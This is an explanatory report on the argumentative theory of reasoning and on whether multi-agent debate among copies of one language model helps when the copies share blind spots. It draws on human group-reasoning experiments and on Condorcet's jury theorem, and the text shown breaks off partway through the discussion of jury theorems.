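# Does critique help when the critics share blind spots? The argumentative theory of reasoning and debate among copies of one language model

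## The argumentative theory of reasoning, and what debate among copies is

The argumentative theory of reasoning holds that human reasoning is mainly for arguing: producing reasons that convince others and evaluating the reasons they give. The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argued for this view in *Why do humans reason?* (2011). An older view, which goes back to Descartes and the ancient Greeks, holds that reasoning exists to help a person reach better beliefs and decisions alone. If Mercier and Sperber are right, people should reason rather badly in private and rather well in a discussion with someone who disagrees.

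AI developers also use discussion. They give the same question to several large language models (the kind of program behind ChatGPT), often copies of a single model, and have each one read the others' answers and revise its own. Mercier (2025) remarks in the encyclopedia entry *Reasoning and Argumentation* that discussions between chatbots appear to reproduce the good effects of discussion between people. But copies of one model may share their mistakes, and whether discussion can still help them depends on why it helps people.

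### Why listeners want reasons

Mercier and Sperber use "reasoning" to mean something much narrower than thinking. People recognise faces, follow sentences and guess where they left their keys without considering reasons for their conclusions. They reason when they look for reasons to support a claim or judge whether the reasons they have heard support it.

The explanation for why people do this starts with communication. Humans depend heavily on what others tell them, and speakers can sometimes gain by misleading. Listeners who believed everything would be harmed by it and would eventually stop listening, leaving speakers no reason to talk. Sperber, Clément and colleagues proposed in *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010) that people have a set of mental mechanisms for guarding against misinformation, which they called epistemic vigilance. The two that matter most for the theory are adjusting trust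 to the speaker's competence and goodwill, and checking whether the message fits with what the listener already believes.

Guarding against messages in this way also leads people to reject true ones. Mercier's 2016 review of the evidence, *The Argumentative Theory*, gives the example of Sarah, who plans to take subway line A. Martin tells her to take line B. She may not trust him enough to change her plans on his word alone, but she probably will if he says that line A wasn't working this morning. An argument works by starting from premises that the listener already accepts, or will take on trust, and showing that rejecting the conclusion would now be less coherent than accepting it. Sarah doesn't have to rely on Martin's judgement about routes, because she can see for herself that a broken line is a reason to take another one. She therefore accepts the message, and both of them are better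 off.

### Biased speakers and demanding listeners

Sarah and Martin are also choosing a flat. She prefers one in Soho and he prefers one in Brooklyn. Martin says that his commute from Brooklyn would be shorter, but he doesn't add that hers would be longer, since that would help her case. This is an example of myside bias, the tendency to argue overwhelmingly for one's own view and against the opposing one. Mercier and Sperber mostly call it confirmation bias.

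Martin is lazy as well. He could have foreseen that Sarah would bring up her own commute and prepared an answer. But she might equally have said that she has had the longer journey for years, that the new route runs through rough parts of the city, or that she would be travelling at rush hour. Preparing for all of these takes more effort than waiting to hear which one she raises. When she objects that her journey would be longer, he replies that she goes to work only twice a week and he goes every weekday. His argument ends up as strong as if he had planned it, and Sarah has saved him the effort of anticipating her objection.

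Listening calls for different habits. A listener who accepts weak arguments is easily misled, and one who rejects strong arguments because they are unwelcome loses the information that makes listening worthwhile. So Mercier predicts that people are demanding and fairly objective when they evaluate others' arguments, even arguments against their own opinions. The theory depends on people judging arguments less partially than they produce them, since otherwise discussion would not sort good arguments from bad. Each party searches only one side of the question, which takes little effort, and leaves the checking to the other. Mercier and Sperber call this a division of cognitive labour.

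This part of the theory is also the hardest to test. In one experiment, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read two studies of deterrence with almost identical methods and opposite conclusions, and each side rated the study that contradicted its view as much worse conducted. That looks like biased evaluation. Mercier and Sperber answer that the participants were mostly producing arguments against a conclusion they disliked, whatever their instructions. They may be right, but a defender of the theory could explain away almost any biased verdict this way. Mercier and Sperber concede that production and evaluation interfere with each other in a live exchange and are hard to assess separately. They rely partly on the inference that groups could hardly do as well as they do if their members judged arguments badly. Mercier also reports some more direct support. On certain trick problems,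 people who receive a good argument for the right answer are just as likely to switch if they were confident in their wrong answer as if they were not. He still lists as an open question whether prior belief biases listeners at the moment they hear an argument.

### Dialogue and conflict

Bias and laziness lead to errors when nobody challenges a person's reasoning. In the standard example, someone pays $1.10 for a bat and a ball. The bat is a dollar dearer than the ball, and the question is how much the ball costs. Most people immediately think 10 cents, but the answer is 5 cents. When they think further on their own, they mostly come up with arguments for 10 cents, which they don't examine closely.

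Reasoning should therefore work best when people spend as much of it as possible evaluating what others say. According to Mercier, how much they do this depends on the amount of dialogue and the amount of conflict between opinions. He crosses these two factors in a table, roughly as follows.

| | Little or no conflict | Conflict |
|---|---|---|
| No dialogue | A person with a strong opinion thinks alone, finds supporting arguments and accepts even weak ones. | A person with conflicting intuitions thinks alone; the intuition with the most available arguments wins. |
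| Arguments received, no chance to reply | An inconclusive argument meets a strong opinion. The person thinks up counterarguments, and the argument fails or backfires. | A strong argument meets a strong opinion, or a decent one meets a weak opinion. The person moves towards the argument's conclusion. |
| Dialogue | People who agree exchange arguments. These pile up without much examination, and opinions may become more extreme. | People who disagree exchange arguments and evaluate them. The best-defended opinion, usually the best available, gains influence. |

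In Mercier's scheme, people mostly produce arguments rather than evaluate them, except when they receive an argument strong enough to create conflict or when they talk with someone who disagrees. A person who is torn between two answers but thinking alone still mostly produces arguments, and tends to end up with the answer that is easier to argue for, even if it is not the better one.

The bottom row matters most for debate. Suppose three committee members favour the same plan, each for a slightly different reason. According to Mercier and Landemore (2012), in *Reasoning Is for Arguing*, when they discuss it, each member hears two new reasons for a conclusion she already holds. She has no motive to attack them, so she adds them to her own without testing them and becomes more certain. Mercier and Landemore point out that like-minded people seldom start such a discussion by themselves; generally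 something outside the group makes them, such as a psychologist's instructions or a judge who wants a reasoned verdict. A program that orders several copies of a model to criticise one another is the same kind of outside constraint. Mercier and Landemore suggest that a group take a poll before it starts talking. If everyone agrees, it may do better to skip the discussion or appoint a devil's advocate.

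Argument is much more likely to help when the members disagree, but Mercier claims only that the winning opinion is usually the best *available*. When students solve problems together, he says, argument mostly spreads and combines insights that some of them already have. Mercier and Sperber go a little further, saying that when members propose several different wrong answers, the others may well reject them all, and the group then moves on to new ones. But the first wrong answers still have to differ, or nobody would have a reason to reject them.

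The winning opinion is also only the best-defended one. This makes little difference on a problem with a provable answer, because the right answer has the best argument and one member who sees it can usually convince the others. Psychologists call this pattern "truth wins". On other problems, the most one can expect is that good arguments win, and good arguments sometimes support a wrong answer. Mercier and Sperber mention the geologists who argued against Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift in the early twentieth century. They were wrong because of the limits of what was then known, not because they reasoned poorly. They all shared those limits, so arguing among themselves was unlikely to expose them.

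### What a useful discussion needs

According to the theory, discussion helps only if participants really disagree, evaluate the other side's arguments as well as produce their own, and share some interest in getting the answer right. Mercier writes in the 2025 entry that groups gain from discussion when their members have common incentives but disagree about something. The incentives can be purely epistemic, meaning that everyone does better with more accurate beliefs. Without common incentives, participants have no reason to be constructive.

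Mercier and Landemore are the most exact about evaluation. They count an activity as deliberation to the extent that people use reasoning to gather and evaluate arguments for and against a proposition. Public deliberation also requires a feedback loop between at least two opinions. One person argues from her opinion, and a second examines the argument from his own standpoint and responds with another argument, often an objection. The first person then examines that response from her standpoint. Much ordinary talk fails this test. Two actors who recite the transcript of a debate are not deliberating, because they use memory rather than reasoning. A listener who uses each argument only to prompt a counterargument, without giving it a chance to change his mind, is not deliberating either. An opinion plays no part in the deliberation if its holder never voices it or if nobody evaluates it.

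One person can in principle debate alone, by arguing two sides in her head and letting either win. Mercier and Landemore call this private deliberation and think it can work, though it takes effort to overcome myside bias. A single copy of a model that reconsiders its own answer is attempting much the same thing.

According to the theory, a group needs members with different opinions. People often summarise this, a little loosely, as a need for diverse biases. Different biases are useful because they produce different opinions, and because each member then searches for arguments that the others neglect. Ten people who all believe that the ball costs 10 cents have as much myside bias as any other ten, but their biases all favour the same answer.

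### The evolutionary claim, and why it can be set aside

Mercier and Sperber make a claim about evolution as well as one about performance. They use "function" in the biologist's sense, to mean an effect of a trait that explains why the trait evolved and persisted. They acknowledge that such a claim can look like a "just so story", an untestable tale about the distant past. They answer that a faculty that evolved for arguing should have recognisable strengths and weaknesses, which experimenters can look for now.

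The psychologist Jonathan Evans made the main objection in a commentary published alongside the 2011 article. He is willing to grant that reasoning evolved primarily as argumentation. But traits that evolve for one purpose often come to serve another, and Evans thinks reasoning came to support hypothetical thinking, the ability to work out the consequences of things that have never happened. For example, politicians have refrained from using nuclear weapons on their enemies since 1945, presumably because they could anticipate the catastrophe. Learning from past successes alone would not have taught them to do that. The philosopher Keith Frankish similarly argued that individuals have co-opted reasoning for private use.

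In reply, Mercier and Sperber do not rule out other uses of reasoning, but they observe that people can play wind instruments with their mouths without that being the mouth's function. They also find it unclear what reasoning adds to foresight beyond what imagination and simulation already provide. Their main argument rests on the failings of solitary reasoning, which make more sense in a faculty for arguing than in one for private thought. This is a respectable argument, but only an inference to the best explanation, and they admit that most of their predictions can also be derived from other theories. The philosopher Kourken Michaelian has also challenged the premise about vigilance. Sperber (2013) responded in *Speakers are honest because hearers are vigilant*, defending the view that speakers are honest largely because their listeners are on guard.

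This report does not need to settle any of this, because language models did not evolve. Engineers trained them to predict text, much of it written by people, and then trained them further to give answers that score well. If discussion improves the answers of a group of models, the reason is how they produce and evaluate arguments now, whatever the origin of those abilities. But the evolutionary account also gives some reason to expect that people judge arguments better than they produce them. There is no comparable reason to expect this of language models, so researchers have to measure whether they show the same asymmetry.

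### Copies, and how they debate

In their 2011 reply, Mercier and Sperber noted that AI reasoning programs typically generated arguments without any exchange between two agents. They took this as a hint that the dialogue-like form of human thought needs a social explanation. Engineers have since built AI systems in which agents argue with each other.

A language model consists mainly of a very large set of numbers, its weights, which the developer fixes by training. Given some text, the program uses the weights to compute a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). It picks a token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. Copies are instances that run on the same weights. If the program always picked the most probable token, copies given the same question would, in principle, all write the same answer. Usually, though, it samples tokens at random according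 to their probabilities. One copy might start the bat-and-ball problem with "Let the ball cost x" and another with "Take $1 away from $1.10". Each token affects the probabilities of those that follow, so a small early difference can lead to a different method and result. In the simplest case, copies differ only because of this random sampling, but developers can also give them different instructions or documents.

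How often copies disagree therefore depends on how the model spreads its probability over the possible answers. Suppose that over many runs a model gives one answer to a question 60% of the time and another answer 40% of the time. Three copies will all give the same answer in 0.6³ + 0.4³ = 28% of cases and disagree in the other 72%. Now suppose the copies share a blind spot, a question on which the model gives the same wrong answer in 95% of runs. Three copies will then disagree only about 14% of the time. In about 86% of cases, all three will start from the same mistake and none will object.

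The basic debate procedure is simple. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes it, several instances propose answers and then criticise each other's reasoning over several rounds, and the consensus they reach can be more accurate. Here is how it might go with three copies, A, B and C, and the bat-and-ball puzzle. (Current models find this puzzle easy, so it stands in for something harder.)

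Each copy first receives only the question and writes out its reasoning and an answer. A and C both subtract $1 from $1.10 and answer 10 cents. B lets the ball cost x and the bat x + 1, finds that 2x + 1 = 1.10, and answers 5 cents. A majority vote at this point would return 10 cents.

In the first round of exchange, the program gives each copy a new prompt containing the question, the copy's own answer, the other two answers with their reasoning, and an instruction to examine them and answer again. A and C now see B's equation and can work out that a 10-cent ball means a $1.10 bat and a total of $1.20. B sees that both of its peers answered 10 cents. Suppose A switches to 5 cents, B keeps its answer, and C keeps 10 cents and objects to the equation.

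In the second round the program does the same thing with the revised answers. B now reads C's objection and can respond to it, and C reads that neither of the other copies shares its answer. The program stops after a fixed number of rounds, or as soon as all three agree. If they still differ, it takes the most common answer.

The second round matters because Mercier and Landemore's loop is complete only when somebody considers a response to her own argument, and no copy has done that after a single exchange. B might also have given in to the majority in the first round, and the debate would then have ended in unanimous agreement on the wrong answer, 10 cents. The procedure has many variations, including ones with assigned sides, a separate judge, or different models in place of copies.

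This arrangement does well on one of the theory's requirements, because the copies share a task and nothing in the set-up rewards one for misleading another unless someone assigns them opposing sides. Whether they evaluate each other's reasoning well is a matter for experiment. It is harder to say whether they disagree in the way the theory requires. Sarah and Martin disagree because their situations differ. She knows what her present journey is like and he knows what the new one would save him, and Mercier and Sperber count such differences in information among the reasons why each side is well placed to argue its own case. A and B have the same weights, question and knowledge, and they gave different answers because of a few random draws. They do hold two opinions, with reasons for each, and perhaps the theory needs nothing more. Or perhaps disagreement helps people because each side usually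 draws on something the other lacks, in which case disagreement between copies may not be the kind the theory needs.

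## Experiments with human groups, with and without disagreement

Psychologists can give a group a problem with a known answer, ask each member to solve it alone, and then let the group discuss it. In some groups one member is right from the start, while in others everyone starts with the same mistake. The second kind of group is the nearest human equivalent of copies of one language model that share a blind spot.

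### One right member against the rest

The best-known problem in this research is the selection task, which the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1966. Participants see four cards showing E, K, 4 and 7, and know that each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. They are asked which cards they have to turn over to find out whether every card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Most people pick E alone, or E and 4. The right answer is E and 7. An odd number behind the E would refute the claim, and so would a vowel behind the 7. Nothing behind the 4 could refute it, because consonants may have even numbers too.

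In 1998 David Moshman and Molly Geil had students discuss this task in small groups, and 70 to 80% of them solved it. Only 10 to 20% of students from the same population solved it alone, according to *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups* (Trouche, Sander and Mercier, 2014). In *Experts and laymen grossly underestimate the benefits of argumentation for reasoning* (Mercier, Trouche and colleagues, 2015), people in several countries guessed how individuals and groups would do on the task. Every sample underestimated how much groups would improve on individuals, including a sample of psychologists who study reasoning.

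The gain could come from good arguments, as the argumentative theory predicts. But people who have solved a problem also tend to be more confident, and the others might simply follow whoever sounds most certain. Trouche and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by presenting the arguments in writing. They gave 42 students in Paris three trick problems, including the bat and ball. After answering each one, the student read a printed sheet with another student's answer and justification, without tone of voice or phrases such as "it's obvious" or "I guess". In 40 cases, a student with a wrong answer read an argument for the right one, and 18 of these (45%) led to a switch. None of the 35 cases in which a student with the right answer read an argument for a wrong one did.

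A second experiment used a puzzle. Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes. If Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, who isn't. If she isn't married, Paul is looking at her. Most people answer that it cannot be determined, since they don't know whether Linda is married. Of 166 people who gave this wrong answer, 65 (39%) changed to "yes" after reading one argument for it, and 62 of them could then explain why it was right. None of the 19 people who had understood the puzzle from the start changed their minds.

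Trouche and colleagues tested whether the argument for "yes" had persuaded people just because it sounded appealing. They altered the question so that the same argument no longer proved anything, and showed it to people who had correctly answered that the matter could not be determined. Only one of 26 was persuaded. To check whether they had picked unusually good arguments, they also drew five at random from those that earlier participants had written. These persuaded about half of the people who read them. So people could tell a good argument from a bad one on these puzzles, even when the argument contradicted their own answer and came from a stranger.

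More than half of the people with wrong answers still held on to them after reading a single argument. In conversation they could have objected and heard a reply. When 87 Swiss students worked on the Paul and Linda puzzle, 22% solved it alone and 63% gave the right answer after discussing it in groups of three to five. Eleven of the 22 groups had at least one member who had solved it beforehand, and all eleven ended up with the right answer. In five of them, a single person talked round a group that was unanimous against her. In four of the eleven, the most confident member was somebody else. (The experimenters left out one group that had a right member but rejected her answer, on the grounds that a widower might count as neither married nor unmarried.)

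### Do the reasons matter, or just the answers?

Members of a group learn both what the others think and why they think it. Claidière, Trouche and Mercier (2017) separated the two in *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*. They seated 226 first-year students in Lyon in 12 groups of 11 to 25, and gave each group the bat-and-ball problem and the Paul and Linda puzzle. Everyone worked alone for the first five minutes. Then students in six of the groups could talk to their neighbours, while those in the other six could only look at their neighbours' answers.

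Right answers spread quickly through the groups that talked, even when only 2 students out of 14, or 3 out of 24, had them at the start. Students who had just changed their minds then persuaded others. In the silent groups, students improved no faster once they could see each other's answers than they had while working alone.

Numbers alone had even less effect online. Claidière and colleagues told some participants that 45 out of 50 earlier participants had answered "yes" to the Paul and Linda puzzle, which is the correct answer but counterintuitive to most people. No one who had given the usual wrong answer switched. When the experimenters added an argument for each answer, 62% switched. When they then reversed the numbers, so that 45 of the 50 seemed to favour the wrong answer, 47% still switched to the right one. The difference was not statistically significant.

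Authority was more persuasive than numbers. When the experimenters announced that "yes" was correct, 39% of those who had been wrong accepted it. But only 7 of these 22 people could give a correct and complete argument, and the other 15 were unlikely to teach anyone else much. Arguments held up better when passed from person to person. In another experiment, each participant who came to accept "yes" wrote an argument for the next participant to read, and after eight steps the arguments were as persuasive as at the start. Participants usually rebuilt the argument in their own words instead of copying it, and some who had received only a fragment wrote out the whole argument.

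For *Does discussion make crowds any wiser?*, Mercier and Claidière (2021) recruited 1,958 visitors to a French science festival in 11 towns and divided them into 33 groups averaging almost 60 members. Each group was given one problem, which members thought about alone for five minutes and then discussed with their neighbours for ten. Thirteen groups worked on either the bat and ball problem (a baguette and a sweet in this version) or the Paul and Linda problem. Most members were right in only 2 of these 13 groups before the discussion, and in all 13 afterwards. The share of correct answers rose from 41% to 91% on the baguette problem and from 12% to 84% on Paul and Linda.

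Mercier and Claidière also reanalyzed the Lyon data and report that a majority was right in 3 of 12 groups before discussion and in all 12 after it. Only six groups talked, so they presumably counted each group once per problem. Their result conflicts with the original article, in which Claidière and colleagues describe one discussion group where nobody had the right answer after the solitary phase and the final score was still zero. Unless the later count left that group out, the second figure should be at most 11 of 12. The mistake, if it is one, hardly affects the average benefit of discussion, but it hides the Lyon group that most resembled copies with a shared blind spot.

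Results were more mixed for questions of fact at the festival. Visitors guessed how many lifts there are in the Empire State Building (73) or how many goals were scored at the 2010 World Cup (145). Nearly everyone guessed too low on the lifts, and discussion raised their guesses, which improved the average in all six groups. The typical individual's error on the goals fell from 96 to 52, but the group average improved in only two groups and got worse in the other two. People who had guessed wildly moved towards more sensible numbers, but some had started too high and others too low, so the average hardly changed, and simply averaging the first guesses would have worked about as well as discussion.

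The remaining groups discussed ethical questions, such as how much money a worker should receive for losing a little finger. Mercier and Claidière expected no systematic change in the answers. They put these results in a supplement because the answers were hard to code and there was no right answer to compare them with. The festival had no silent groups, so some of the gains on the other problems may have come from having ten more minutes to think. For the logical problems, the comparison in Lyon makes it unlikely that the extra time was the main cause.

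### When the confident member or the majority wins

Other psychologists have found that the most confident person often determines a group's answer, even in mathematics. Trouche and colleagues review some of this work. In 1997 Paul Zarnoth and Janet Sniezek had pairs of people solve easy mathematical problems. All 24 pairs whose more confident member was right adopted that member's answer, but so did 7 of the 12 pairs whose more confident member was wrong. Nicholas Aramovich and James Larson reached a similar conclusion in 2013. They noticed that this can happen because the only person with the right answer, when not very sure of it, sometimes never mentions it.

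Trouche and colleagues found the same problem when they gave three arithmetic puzzles to French ten-year-olds. On two of the puzzles, groups nearly always adopted the right answer if any member had it. On the third, about a stamp collector who buys and sells, only 8 of 13 groups did, and the most confident children often prevailed whether or not they were right. The children who solved it had sound reasons, but they may have found it hard to contradict a classmate who was sure of the obvious answer.

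The psychologist Patrick Laughlin spent decades studying when groups adopt the correct answer to a problem. He placed problems on a scale from what he called intellective problems, whose answers can be shown to be correct within a system such as logic or arithmetic, to matters of judgement or taste. The harder an answer is to demonstrate, the more members must support it at the start for the group to adopt it. For the most demonstrable problems, one member with the right answer is enough. For somewhat less demonstrable ones, that member needs an ally, a pattern Laughlin called "truth-supported wins". On questions of judgement, a group generally adopts a view only if about two-thirds of its members already hold it.

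Laughlin and Alan Ellis's 1986 definition of demonstrability makes the reason fairly clear. The members must agree on the system of rules that settles the question and have enough information to apply it. Those who are wrong must know enough to recognise the right solution when they see it, and the member who is right must have the ability, motivation and time to show them. A shy child with the right answer to the stamp problem may have lacked the motivation. A person who happens to guess 145 for the number of goals at a World Cup has no way to show that she is right.

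Someone who guesses correctly on a multiple-choice problem is in the same position, which makes one recent result hard to interpret. In *Comparing Individual and Collective Performance in Deductive Reasoning across Content Types*, Massolo and Traversi (2025) asked Argentine psychology students to judge whether the conclusions of eight syllogisms (arguments with two premises and a conclusion) followed. 24 groups judged syllogisms about ordinary facts, and another 25 judged syllogisms about abortion with the same logical forms. Groups outscored individuals on both, by 78% to 71% on ordinary facts and 77% to 67% on abortion. Massolo and Traversi conclude that the correct answer tended to prevail on the factual syllogisms and the majority's answer on the political ones. They suggest that the students may have been defending their opinions about abortion instead of discussing logic, though they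 call this highly speculative.

The conclusion about facts is weaker than it sounds. No group got a factual syllogism right unless at least one member already had, which fits "truth wins". But when only one member was right, the group reached the right answer just 27% of the time. On abortion, groups with one right member did better, reaching the right answer in 7 of 17 cases by the study's own count. Most of the groups that were right had started with several right members, where "truth wins" and "majority wins" predict the same result. Since the only choices were "follows" and "doesn't follow", many of the lone right members had probably guessed. Trouche and colleagues avoided this problem in their later experiments by counting an answer as right only if the person could justify it.

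The evidence that truth wins is therefore strong for a fairly narrow class of problems, those with a short solution that anyone can check once they see it. People ask language models many questions of this kind and many of other kinds.

### When everyone shares the bias

*Bias in Judgment* (Kerr, MacCoun and Kramer, 1996) reviewed research on whether groups reduce or amplify their members' biases and found no general pattern. Kerr and colleagues then used a model that J. H. Davis introduced in 1973, the social decision scheme, which is a rule that gives the probability of each group decision based on the members' first answers. For example, a group might adopt the majority's answer, or the right answer if any member has it. They compared how far individuals and groups depart from an unbiased standard, and found that the difference depends on the size of the group, the kind of bias and its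 strength among individuals, but most of all on the scheme.

To see how much the scheme matters, suppose that five people answer a question independently, each with the same chance of being wrong.

| Chance that each member is wrong | Group wrong if the majority decides | Group wrong if one right member always wins |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 16% | 0.2% |
| 70% | 84% | 17% |
| 95% | 99.9% | 77% |

If most people get a question right, both a majority vote and a discussion in which truth wins make the group more accurate than its members. If 70% get it wrong, a majority vote makes the group less accurate, while the discussion makes it much more accurate. This is roughly the situation with the selection task and the bat and ball problem, which helps explain why discussion looks so effective there. If 95% get it wrong, even a perfect discussion usually fails, because in 77% of groups of five nobody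 starts with the right answer (0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77). Something similar may explain a finding in *Propagation of individual bias through group judgment*, which reports experiments on how people combine uncertain evidence. Majority rule worked well on some problems but failed to reduce individuals' bias on the most difficult ones.

The syllogisms offer some evidence of how a shared bias affects discussion. People tend to accept an invalid argument if they believe its conclusion. On the factual syllogisms, all the students found the same conclusions believable, and Massolo and Traversi found that discussion did not help them reject the invalid arguments for those conclusions. Individuals were right 51% of the time and groups 44%, a difference that was not significant. On valid arguments for conclusions that sounded false, which the same bias leads people to reject, groups improved from 63% to 88%.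 So a group can sometimes overcome a shared bias. One possible reason for the difference is that a member can show that an argument is valid by walking the others through it, but to show that one is invalid she has to think of a case in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false.

Most research on like-minded groups concerns opinions rather than right and wrong answers. After talking among themselves, people who lean the same way tend to lean further. Psychologists call this group polarization, and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein has described it as a law. Mercier and Landemore point out that the groups in Sunstein's examples shared a view beforehand. When the members start out divided, they generally move closer together. Mercier and Landemore cite a study by Kasper Hansen in which people received new information about a political issue. When they talked about it with family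 and friends, they mostly learned facts that supported their own side. At an organised weekend discussion with people who held other views, they learned more of the facts that supported the opposing side.

A more extreme opinion isn't necessarily less accurate, so polarization doesn't show that like-minded groups get further from the truth. A better test is to return to problems with known answers and look at groups in which nobody was right at first. Trouche and colleagues report enough detail to examine such groups on four problems.

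| Problem | Groups with a right member that ended right | Groups with no right member that ended right |
|---|---|---|
| Paul and Linda (students) | 11 of 11 | 3 of 11 |
| Arithmetic puzzle A (children) | 6 of 6 | 1 of 17 |
| Arithmetic puzzle B (children) | 8 of 9 | 6 of 14 |
| Stamp collector (children) | 8 of 13 | 2 of 6 |

In total, 33 of the 39 groups with a member who started with the right answer succeeded. Groups without one did much worse, but a quarter of them (12 of 48) still succeeded. Moshman and Geil also saw some groups solve the selection task when no member had solved it alone.

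The three student groups are the most interesting, because every member had begun with the same answer, "cannot be determined". On the argumentative theory, they had no reason to criticise one another, though they may have done so anyway. Another possibility is that someone in each group found the solution simply by thinking again. In pilot studies for the same article, about 5% of people changed their answer while writing out a justification for it. If each of four people has a 5% chance of seeing the solution on a second look, at least one will see it in 19% of groups, and can then try to persuade the others. That would account for about two groups in eleven, compared with the three observed. The estimate is rough, since some of the changes in the pilot studies may not have been towards the right answer. Still, it suggests that these groups might have needed only another chance to think,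 and the experiment had no comparison group that thought again without talking. Copies of a model also get another chance whenever they produce a new answer, so a debate needs to be compared with a single copy revising its answer alone.

Discussion can also make a group's answers worse when its members lack a concept that the problem requires. In a 1993 experiment by Iris Levin and Sara Druyan, which Trouche and colleagues discuss, 13-year-olds considered a physics problem that required them to distinguish ordinary speed from angular speed. They gave more wrong answers after discussing it than before. Trouche and colleagues think that the children with the wrong answer may have had better reasons, given what 13-year-olds know about physics, and not just more confidence. They make a similar point about Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, which people who have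 never learned it can hardly invent during a conversation. In such cases, being good at judging arguments offers little protection and may even help the wrong answer spread.

Disagreement among people who are all wrong is more promising. Mercier and Landemore describe an experiment by Sniezek and Rebecca Henry in which groups of three estimated how many Americans die from various causes. Nearly a third of the groups were more accurate than their best member. Groups whose members' first estimates were further apart did best. Many of the improved estimates lay outside the range of the first ones, so those groups can't just have chosen one member's estimate or averaged them. They seem to have combined different information. This gives some support to Mercier and Sperber's suggestion that a group can reject several wrong answers and go on to a new one.

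### Real dissenters and appointed ones

In 2001, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues tested whether a devil's advocate, the remedy Mercier and Landemore suggest for unanimous groups, works as well as someone who actually disagrees.

Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes one of these experiments. Each participant considered how much compensation to award in a legal case and exchanged views with what she believed were three other people, though the experimenters had written all of their messages in advance. She learned from a first ballot that two of the others agreed with her that the award should be low. In one condition, the third person agreed as well. In the others, he argued for a high award, either because he believed in it or because the experimenter had asked him to play devil's advocate. His arguments were worded identically in both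 cases. Afterwards, the participant listed her thoughts about the case.

People who had faced the devil's advocate mainly thought of more reasons for the view they already held, while a sincere dissenter got people to think about the other side as well. In a further experiment, Nemeth's team asked groups to solve a problem and varied what they knew about the advocate's real opinion. Groups with a sincere minority produced better results than those with any version of the advocate. Nemeth's explanation, in the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, is that you can't really argue with someone who is pretending. If an advocate will not change his mind, you have little reason to work out what might change it. Nemeth also says that a majority gets its power from being unanimous, and that even a challenger who is wrong frees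 others to think for themselves.

Stefan Schulz-Hardt, Marc Jochims and Dieter Frey (2002) compared real disagreement with the use of a devil's advocate in groups that talked face to face. They put 201 employees and managers into groups of three to make a business decision, and looked at which further information each group asked to read. Groups usually ask for material that supports what they already prefer. Some groups had one member who privately favoured a different option, while others were unanimous, and some of each kind used a devil's advocate. Real disagreement did more than the advocate to stop groups from asking only for supporting material, partly because members of divided groups were less confident.

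Schulz-Hardt and other colleagues later set a harder task, in which 135 groups of three chose among four job candidates and no member could identify the best one from the information she had been given. Groups that began by agreeing on an inferior candidate hardly ever found the best one. Groups that began divided found the best candidate more often, even if no member had favoured that candidate at first, because they talked for longer and brought out more of the information. They did better still if a member had favoured the best candidate from the start.

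Appointed dissent could still work among copies, despite the result of Nemeth's experiment. The arguments there were the same in both conditions, so the difference came from what the listener believed about the speaker. People care whether an opponent is sincere, and they may resent or discount one who isn't. A language model might respond to insincerity differently or not at all. The result of the job-candidate experiment depends less on such attitudes. Disagreement helped there because it made people share information that the others lacked, and copies that have all read the same prompt have no such information to share.

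### When the other person's argument is your own

One experiment comes close to making a person argue with a copy of herself. In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (2016), Emmanuel Trouche, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and Hugo Mercier had participants solve a series of reasoning problems and write an argument for each answer. The participants then went through the problems again. Each time, they saw a reminder of their own answer, along with a different answer and an argument for it from another participant, and decided whether that argument convinced them.

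On one of the problems, the experimenters showed each participant an answer she had not given, labelled as hers, and her real answer and argument, labelled as somebody else's. Some people noticed the swap. Among those who didn't, more than half (56% in one experiment and 58% in another) rejected the argument they had written a few minutes before. They rejected their own arguments more often when the answer was invalid than when it was valid, so they weren't simply being contrary.

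This illustrates the "lazy" half of Mercier and Sperber's account. People let weak arguments pass when they produce them but catch many of the same weaknesses when the arguments seem to come from someone else. It also partly answers the worry about copies that differ only by a few random draws. The author and critic were the same person, with the same knowledge and habits of thought, and the critic still caught some of the author's errors. So a critic doesn't always need to know something the author doesn't. It may be enough to judge arguments more strictly than one writes them, though this doesn't show whether language models do that.

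The trick worked only because the experimenters had given the participant another answer to defend, so she believed that she and the other person disagreed. Copies that all start with the same wrong answer have no such disagreement. The Paris experiment with printed arguments gives an idea of what happens then. In roughly 50 cases, a student read an argument for the answer he or she had just given, whether right or wrong, and only one had second thoughts.

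## What probability theory says about voting and discussion among copies

The simplest alternative to having copies argue is to have them vote. A vote's accuracy depends on how often the copies make the same mistakes, but not on how well they judge arguments, since no copy has to persuade another. Elementary probability shows which questions a vote will get right and how much better discussion could do.

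### Condorcet's jury theorem

The French mathematician Condorcet published the best-known result about majority votes in 1785. The version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) assumes that a group chooses between two answers, one of which is correct, and that each member is right with the same probability p, which is greater than 1/2, independently of the others. Adding members then makes the majority more likely to be right (as long as the total stays odd, to avoid ties), and the probability approaches 1 as the group grows. If p is 0.6, the majority is right 65% of the time in a group of three, 75% in a group of 11 and 98% in a group of 101.

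Independence here means that learning that one voter was right gives no information about whether another was. A secret ballot stops voters from copying each other, but it doesn't guarantee independence. Jurors who have all heard the same convincing liar will tend to make the same mistake even if they never speak to one another. Their errors can also have other causes in common, such as shared concepts and methods or a courtroom so hot that nobody can concentrate.

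Copies of a language model satisfy part of this condition exactly. They sample their tokens separately, so their results on a given question are independent, and each copy has the same chance p of being right. But p varies from question to question. If we don't know which question the copies received and learn that copy A got it right, we should suspect that the question was easy and expect copy B to have got it right too. The copies' results are therefore correlated across questions, entirely because p varies.

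Applying the theorem to one question at a time makes the copies' votes independent, but the theorem then requires p, each copy's chance of answering correctly, to be above 1/2 on that question. On a shared blind spot, p is close to zero. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a fundamental tension between the theorem's two conditions. The more common causes one holds fixed to make the votes independent, the more likely it is that some of those causes are misleading and that most voters will be wrong when they occur.

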